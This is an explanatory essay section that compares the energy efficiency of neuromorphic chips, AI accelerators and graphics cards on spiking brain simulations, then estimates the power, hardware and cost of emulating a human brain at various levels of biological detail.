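The lowest figures come from machines that keep synapses close to the circuits that use them, but they also have the narrowest boundaries. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, used four Graphcore processors, which were designed for AI. Each has 1,472 cores with their own memory, so the whole network fits on the chips. The processors simulated 15 minutes of activity in about 40 seconds, and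 the energy per event was:

11,362 J ÷ (222.6 million spikes × 3,880 synapses per neuron) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ J, or 13 nanojoules

This is an average of about 290 W for the four processors, excluding the computer that controls them. If that computer drew 200 W, as Kurth and colleagues' server did before the simulation began, the energy figure would rise to about 22 nanojoules. That is still less than half of neuroAIx's 48 nanojoules, but the advantage is smaller than in the published figures.

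### Where are the dedicated neuromorphic chips?

The neuromorphic chips with the lowest advertised energy figures are missing from the table. Schöfmann and colleagues note that TrueNorth and Loihi restrict the delays between neurons, the way neurons behave and the precision of synapse strengths. BrainScaleS-2 has only 131,072 synapses per chip, so the network would need more than 2,000 chips.

The older BrainScaleS-1 has run a reduced version of the network. Its wafer, a silicon disc holding 384 connected chips, has 43 million synapses, about a seventh of what the full model needs. Senk and colleagues report that it ran 10,000 times faster than biology and used less than 12 nanojoules per event. They left the result out of their main comparison because the network was different.

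Loihi's published figures allow a guess at how much energy a dedicated digital chip would use. The benchmark updates every neuron 10,000 times per simulated second, or about 0.8 times for each synaptic event. At 52 pJ per update and 23.6 pJ per event, Loihi would use about 65 pJ per event before static power. That is about 200 times less than the Graphcore processors use, so dedicated chips may well be more efficient on this network. But the network would need at least 18 Loihi chips, even with 8-bit synaptic strengths, and static power could make up most of the total, as it did for SpiNNaker.

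All the measured results are far above the brain's 30 to 300 femtojoules. Even 9 nanojoules is 30,000 times the upper end of that range, and the 9-nanojoule figure excludes the energy used by most of the computer.

### Why AI chips can look close to the brain

Other comparisons reach very different results for conventional hardware. Kipelkin, Kamenko and Ivošević (2026) convert measurements from several kinds of hardware into energy per synaptic event. Their figures are mostly between 100 and 100,000 picojoules for conventional neural networks on graphics processors, AI chips and FPGAs, and between 1 and 10 picojoules for digital spiking chips. By these figures, spiking chips are usually at least ten times more efficient.

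Olin-Ammentorp compared 170 AI accelerators with the brain and found that some approach or pass the less efficient end of the brain's range, about 0.29 pJ per operation. Most fall short of it, and those that come closest tend to use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers.

Both results can be right because the energy per operation depends heavily on how often a chip can reuse the data it fetches. Conventional neural networks consist mostly of large, regular multiplications, so a chip can load a connection's strength once and apply it to many inputs, which is called batching. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per output as m + k ÷ b, where m is the energy for each input, k is the energy to load the network from memory, and b is the number of inputs in the batch. A large batch therefore leaves very little loading energy per output. The formula has the same form as the one for static power.

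Accelerator ratings describe chips doing dense arithmetic. Kipelkin and colleagues' figures for conventional hardware are also for dense networks, so the difference between the ratings and their figures probably comes from how fully each network used its chip. A small network that handles one input at a time leaves much of a graphics processor idle, and the processor has to reload the network's connection strengths for every input.

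Spiking networks make reusing data much harder, because each spike usually comes from a different neuron with a different list of synapses. In Schöfmann and colleagues' program, each synapse takes up seven bytes: four for its strength, two for its target and one for its delay. Delivering a spike means reading those seven bytes, then reading and rewriting a four-byte total for the receiving neuron. The processor moves 15 bytes to do one addition, and it can rarely reuse the synapse's data before it has to load data for other spikes.

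Ordinary processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache to avoid slow trips to main memory. This works poorly when the data are scattered. Kurth and colleagues found that, with half of their server's cores in use, 43% of cache lookups failed when the active cores were packed together and 25% failed when they were spread out so that each had more cache.

The work is also divided unevenly among threads. In the Graphcore simulation, the 35,328 parallel threads each processed an average of 2.7 synaptic events per time step, but Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that the busiest processed about 18. The other threads had to wait for it, and the processors drew power in the meantime.

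The RTX 4090 workstation uses 74 nanojoules per event, about 250,000 times the 0.29 picojoules per operation that the best accelerators reach. An AI chip can therefore come close to the brain's energy per operation on dense arithmetic and still be very inefficient at delivering spikes.

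## What would the hardware for emulating a human brain cost?

A whole-brain emulation is a running model of a particular brain that reproduces its internal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. The quickest way to estimate the power it would need is to multiply a machine's energy per synaptic event by the number of synaptic events in a brain each second, taken here as 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. The table shows the results for TrueNorth at 26 picojoules per event, and for Graphcore processors at 13 nanojoules and SpiNNaker at 0.6 microjoules, both when simulating the cortical microcircuit. It assumes a round electricity price of 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, at which drawing one kilowatt continuously costs about $880 a year.

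| Energy per event | Machine | Power at 10¹⁴ events per second | Power at 10¹⁵ events per second | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 pJ | TrueNorth | 2.6 kW | 26 kW | $2,300 to $23,000 |
| 13 nJ | Graphcore | 1.3 MW | 13 MW | $1.1 million to $11 million |
| 0.6 µJ | SpiNNaker | 60 MW | 600 MW | $53 million to $530 million |

The 2.6 kW in the top row is about what an electric kettle draws, but the calculation covers only synaptic events. A machine also has to store every synapse, including the silent ones, and the hardware that stores them draws power all the time.

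### Every synapse takes up memory

A TrueNorth chip has 256 million synapses, so 10¹⁴ synapses need about 390,000 chips. At 70 milliwatts each, the chips would draw 27 kW, ten times the figure in the table, because the 26 pJ figure is for a much busier network than the brain. According to VentureBeat's *IBM delivers a piece of its brain-inspired supercomputer to Livermore national lab*, a board with 16 TrueNorth chips draws about 7 W, of which the chips use 2.5 W. The roughly 24,000 boards needed would draw about 170 kW in total.

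The gap is much larger for Hala Point. One system can process 380 trillion events a second, so about a quarter of a system could handle 10¹⁴ events a second, using roughly 0.7 kW. But each system has only 128 billion synapses, so storing 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 780 systems drawing up to 2 MW. They would probably draw less, because they would be working at about 1/3,000 of their peak rate. Matching the brain's 86 billion neurons, at 1.15 billion per system, would take only 75 systems and 0.2 MW, but they would have less than a tenth of the synapses.

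Even 780 Hala Points may be far too few, because the advertised number of synapses leaves only about one bit of memory for each, as with the first Loihi. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) give 120 usable cores per chip, with 128 kilobytes of synaptic memory per core. At 8 bits per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses would need about 5,500 Hala Points drawing up to 14 MW. Wang and colleagues also point out that TrueNorth's neurons can have only 256 inputs each, far fewer than most neurons in the cortex.

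Neurons also need updating, whether or not they fire. At the 52 pJ per update reported for the first Loihi, updating 86 billion neurons every millisecond would take about 4.5 kW. The 0.1-millisecond steps that the cortical microcircuit needs would raise that to 45 kW. At Loihi's incremental energy per synaptic event, 10¹⁴ events a second would take only 2.4 kW.

The number of neurons, rather than the memory needed for synapses, determines how many SpiNNaker2 chips a human brain emulation would need. Blocks and Files' *Sandia turns on brain-like storage-free supercomputer* (2025) reports that each board has 48 chips and 96 gigabytes of external memory. At seven bytes per synapse, as in the Graphcore simulation, 10¹⁴ synapses would need the external memory of about 350,000 chips. But at 150,000 neurons per chip, 86 billion neurons would need about 570,000 chips, 16 times as many as the machine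 at TU Dresden has.

One RTX 4090 graphics card has simulated the cortical microcircuit, which has 3 × 10⁸ synapses. At one microcircuit per card, 10¹⁴ synapses would need about 330,000 cards, not counting networking. The card ran nearly four times faster than real time, and its 74 nanojoules per event imply that the workstation drew about 260 W. If each card had enough memory for all the microcircuits it could simulate in real time, about 90,000 cards would be enough, and their workstations would draw about 24 MW.

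| Machine | What sets its size | Hardware for 10¹⁴ synapses | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | Synapses | 390,000 chips | 27 kW for the chips, about 170 kW with boards |
| SpiNNaker2 | Neurons | 570,000 chips | About 0.7 MW for the chips |
| Hala Point, as advertised | Synapses | 780 systems | Up to 2 MW |
| Hala Point, 8-bit strengths | Synapses | 5,500 systems | Up to 14 MW |
| RTX 4090, one microcircuit each | Synapses | 330,000 cards | Up to 87 MW |
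| RTX 4090, fully used | Speed | 90,000 cards | 24 MW |

At 10¹⁵ synapses, the figures in the rows determined by the number of synapses or by speed would be ten times larger. None of the figures include the equipment needed to connect so many machines.

### A fruit-fly brain on Loihi 2

Wang and colleagues tested how well a real brain's wiring fits on neuromorphic chips by running the connectome (complete wiring diagram) of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, on 12 Loihi 2 chips.

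Connections in a brain are very uneven, which made the model hard to fit into each core's small memory. Most of the fly's neurons have a modest number of inputs, but one has 10,356. The first attempt used 20 chips, and the researchers still had to cap the number of inputs per neuron at 4,096. They then noticed that many inputs to the same neuron had identical strengths, so those inputs could share one entry in memory. This lowered the largest number of entries for any neuron from 10,356 to 165, but required more messages between cores. Sharing entries works only if the strengths never change, so the model can't learn.

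The model also simplifies the brain by treating each neuron as a single point, merging the 50 million synapses into 15 million connections, giving every connection the same delay and storing each connection's strength in 9 bits. When the researchers stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons, most of the firing rates matched those in a conventional simulation. They traced the remaining differences to the cap on connection strengths and a change in how the stimulus reached the neurons.

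In that experiment, Loihi 2 simulated a second of activity in 54 milliseconds, compared with 4.4 seconds for Brian 2, a widely used simulation program. Aimone calls this a hundredfold speed-up in *Is Neuromorphic Computing Ready to Deliver on Its Promise to Advance Neuroscience?* But only about 0.3% of the fly's neurons were active. When every neuron fired once a second, the chips took 0.28 seconds, about 37 times faster than Brian 2. At 40 spikes a second, they took 5.8 seconds and were only 2.4 times faster. Brian 2 is also a fairly weak baseline, since carefully tuned programs have greatly sped up simulations of the cortical microcircuit on ordinary hardware.

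The number of chips matters more for the cost of emulating a human brain. The fly model used twelve chips for 50 million synapses, or about 4 million per chip, roughly a thirtieth of the advertised 120 million. At that density, a human brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would need 24 million chips, or about 21,000 Hala Points drawing up to 54 MW in total. Better software could probably reduce the number of chips, since the fly model filled only 56% of the cores' memory on average. A model that learns would need more chips, because its synapses could no longer share entries.

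### What would it cost to buy?

Prices for neuromorphic machines are hard to find. The clearest is for TrueNorth. *IBM Unveils a Computer Inspired by the Human Brain* (Hackett, 2016) reports that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory paid $1 million for a 16-chip machine, which has 4 billion synapses (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2016). At that price, hardware for 10¹⁴ synapses would cost about $24 billion. Its electricity, at 170 kW, would cost about $150,000 a year.

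The $24 billion estimate is almost certainly too high for a large order. The Livermore machine was the first of its kind, and VentureBeat describes the $1 million as a contract, which may have covered more than hardware. But even if the price fell a thousandfold, buying the chips would cost as much as 160 years of electricity, so energy per synaptic event has little effect on the total cost for chips this efficient.

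SpiNNaker is also hard to price. A member of the team said in a thread on the project's user forum (Singh, 2025, *SpiNNaker*) that they had sold their last first-generation boards about two years earlier. SpiNNcloud, a spin-off from TU Dresden, now sells SpiNNaker2. Intel built Loihi 2 mainly for research, so a market price for Hala Point may not mean much.

Every $1,000 in the price of a graphics card adds $330 million to the cost of a 330,000-card machine. Electricity matters more here, since running the machine at 24 to 87 MW would cost about $21 million to $76 million a year.

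### How much detail does an emulation need?

All these estimates assume that a neuron is a point with a voltage and that a synapse needs little more than one number for its strength. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) also considered emulations that need more detail. They listed eleven levels of detail, from whole brain modules down to quantum interactions, and estimated the memory and computing each would need. The spiking models described so far are at level 4. The table shows some of the levels, with power calculated from the 0.04 nanojoules per arithmetic operation that Sandberg later gave for the Nvidia Titan X graphics card.

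| Level | What the model includes | Memory | Operations per second | Forecast year for $1 million | Power on Titan X cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Spiking neurons and synapses | 8 petabytes | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 | 40 MW |
| 5 | Also ion channels and currents in each part of a neuron | 10 petabytes | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 | 400 GW |
| 6 | Also concentrations of metabolites and transmitters | 1,000 petabytes | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 | 400 TW |
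| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10¹¹ petabytes | 10⁴³ | 2111 to 2201 | More than the Sun's output |

Level 5 needs about as much memory as level 4 but 10,000 times as much computing. Newer chips are more efficient than the Titan X, but even a hundredfold improvement would leave level 5 at 4 GW. The level 4 figure may be too low, because the roadmap's inputs (10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations each and 1,000 steps a second) multiply to 10¹⁹ operations a second.

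Sandberg and Bostrom polled experts at a workshop, and most thought that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more optimistic about simpler models, and two thought that emulation might at first need level 8 or 9, the levels that track the states and positions of protein complexes.

The optimistic forecasts, which extended the trend in supercomputer prices, were wrong. They predicted that $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2019. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical price of a supercomputer at $600 million, and El Capitan, one of the fastest, reaches 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The slower forecasts, based on ordinary computers, could still be right.

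Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues also made their own hardware estimates. Their simple scenario uses point neurons, with synapses whose effect rises and fades smoothly. In the more complex one, each neuron has five compartments with ion channels, and synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use. The report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives about 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and 10¹⁹ operations a second for a human-scale simulation. A model of that size would fit in El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of fast memory.

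The 10¹⁹ figure is much larger than the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second because a conventional simulation may update every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second, even if the synapse receives only one spike in that time. Event-driven programs, like neuromorphic chips, update a synapse only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this would reduce the computation by a few orders of magnitude. The reduction is smaller when many neurons fire at once, and models with ion channels are harder to run this way because their state changes continuously.

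That leaves memory and communication as the main hardware limits. Peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed of links between chips has grown only 1.4-fold over the same period. Lu and colleagues carried out the largest human-scale run that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, simulating 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Even if speed rose in proportion to the number of processors, which is unlikely, running it in real time would take more than 900,000 of them. But its neurons fired 7 to 30 times a second, well above what a human cortex can sustain, so a more realistic network would have been easier to run.

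A 2026 essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, estimates that one real-time emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 processors equivalent to Nvidia's H100. It assumes 3 to 5 petabytes for the state of the synapses and 80 gigabytes of memory per processor. Storing that much data would take 37,500 to 62,500 processors, so most of the essay's range requires some compression. The essay's estimate is still far below 330,000 graphics cards, mainly because it assumes that each processor's memory is full.

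Neither of Zanichelli and colleagues' scenarios includes long-term learning, so the emulated brain could not form new memories. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but not longer. People can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, which suggests that moment-to-moment signalling tolerates some error. Learning seems more delicate, because drugs, lack of sleep and even small genetic differences alter it through chemical processes that simple models leave out. An emulation meant to run for days may therefore need some of the chemistry at level 6, though possibly in a simplified form updated less often than the spikes.

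### Why more hardware would not be enough

According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main barrier to better models is a lack of good experimental data. The roundworm *C. elegans* is strong evidence for this. It has about 300 neurons, which any modern computer can simulate, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, but nobody has produced a faithful emulation of it. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but much about how strongly and how quickly they affect each other remains unknown.

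Human data are much scarcer. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see every synapse is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Expert reviewers spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting errors in the computer's tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect that recording every neuron in a living human brain will never be possible, so researchers would have to infer the neurons' behaviour from their structure.

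The scan could cost more than the computer. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* uses a budget of $100 billion for a human connectome, a little over $1 per neuron. Among the hardware estimates, only the one for TrueNorth at its 2016 price is close to that total. A cheaper scanning method could change the comparison. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests about $4 billion with expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can see its synapses, but no one has tried this on anything close to a whole human brain.

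### The 10-terawatt claim

The physicist Krauss (2015), in *What, Me Worry?*, claimed that a computer with the storage and processing capability of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, which is within a factor of two of humanity's total power consumption. This estimate is much higher than any of the level 4 figures above. The brain uses about 10 W, so computers would have to become 10¹² times more efficient to match it. That takes 40 doublings, or 120 years at one doubling every three years.

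Krauss does not explain what model of the brain the 10-terawatt figure is based on, so Sandberg worked backwards from it. Computers in use at the time averaged about 25 nanojoules per operation, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Most estimates of the brain's computing are lower, with a median of 10¹⁸ in one collection. Titan X cards would need 40 MW to perform that many operations a second, 1/250,000 of Krauss's figure. Sandberg also cites a doubling time of 1.57 years for energy efficiency, which would shorten the 120 years to 63 even if the 10 terawatts were right.

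The microcircuit measurements also suggest that Krauss's figure of 10 terawatts makes sense only for a much more detailed model. Spread over 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second, 10 terawatts is 10 to 100 millijoules per event. Even SpiNNaker's poor result in 2018, 5.9 microjoules per event, was at least 1,700 times lower. On Titan X cards, 10 terawatts would power about 2.5 × 10²³ operations a second, which falls between the requirements for levels 5 and 6.

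At those levels, physics also limits how efficient an emulation can become. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ J of heat (Landauer's principle). If each of level 5's 10²² operations per second erased a single bit, the computer would release 30 W, and ordinary arithmetic erases many bits per operation. A conventional computer at body temperature therefore could not run that model on the brain's 20 W. A colder computer might, or a reversible one that avoids erasing information.

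Krauss was writing about thinking machines in general, and Sandberg's main objection is that we can't infer how much energy other kinds of AI need from the energy needed to emulate a brain. An emulation has to reproduce billions of neurons firing, whatever the task, which a program that does the task directly can skip. For example, a computer sorts a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour. Simulating the person's neurons for that hour would produce the same sorted list but use far more energy than the sorting program.

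Even a brain model can be simplified to need far less computation. Sandberg notes that a detailed model of a neuron's ion currents takes about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond, while a simpler one that produces similar spikes takes 13. Today's AI systems go much further, doing a great deal of intellectual work without simulating biological neurons. But Sandberg acknowledges that a badly designed AI system could use far more energy than a brain for the same task.
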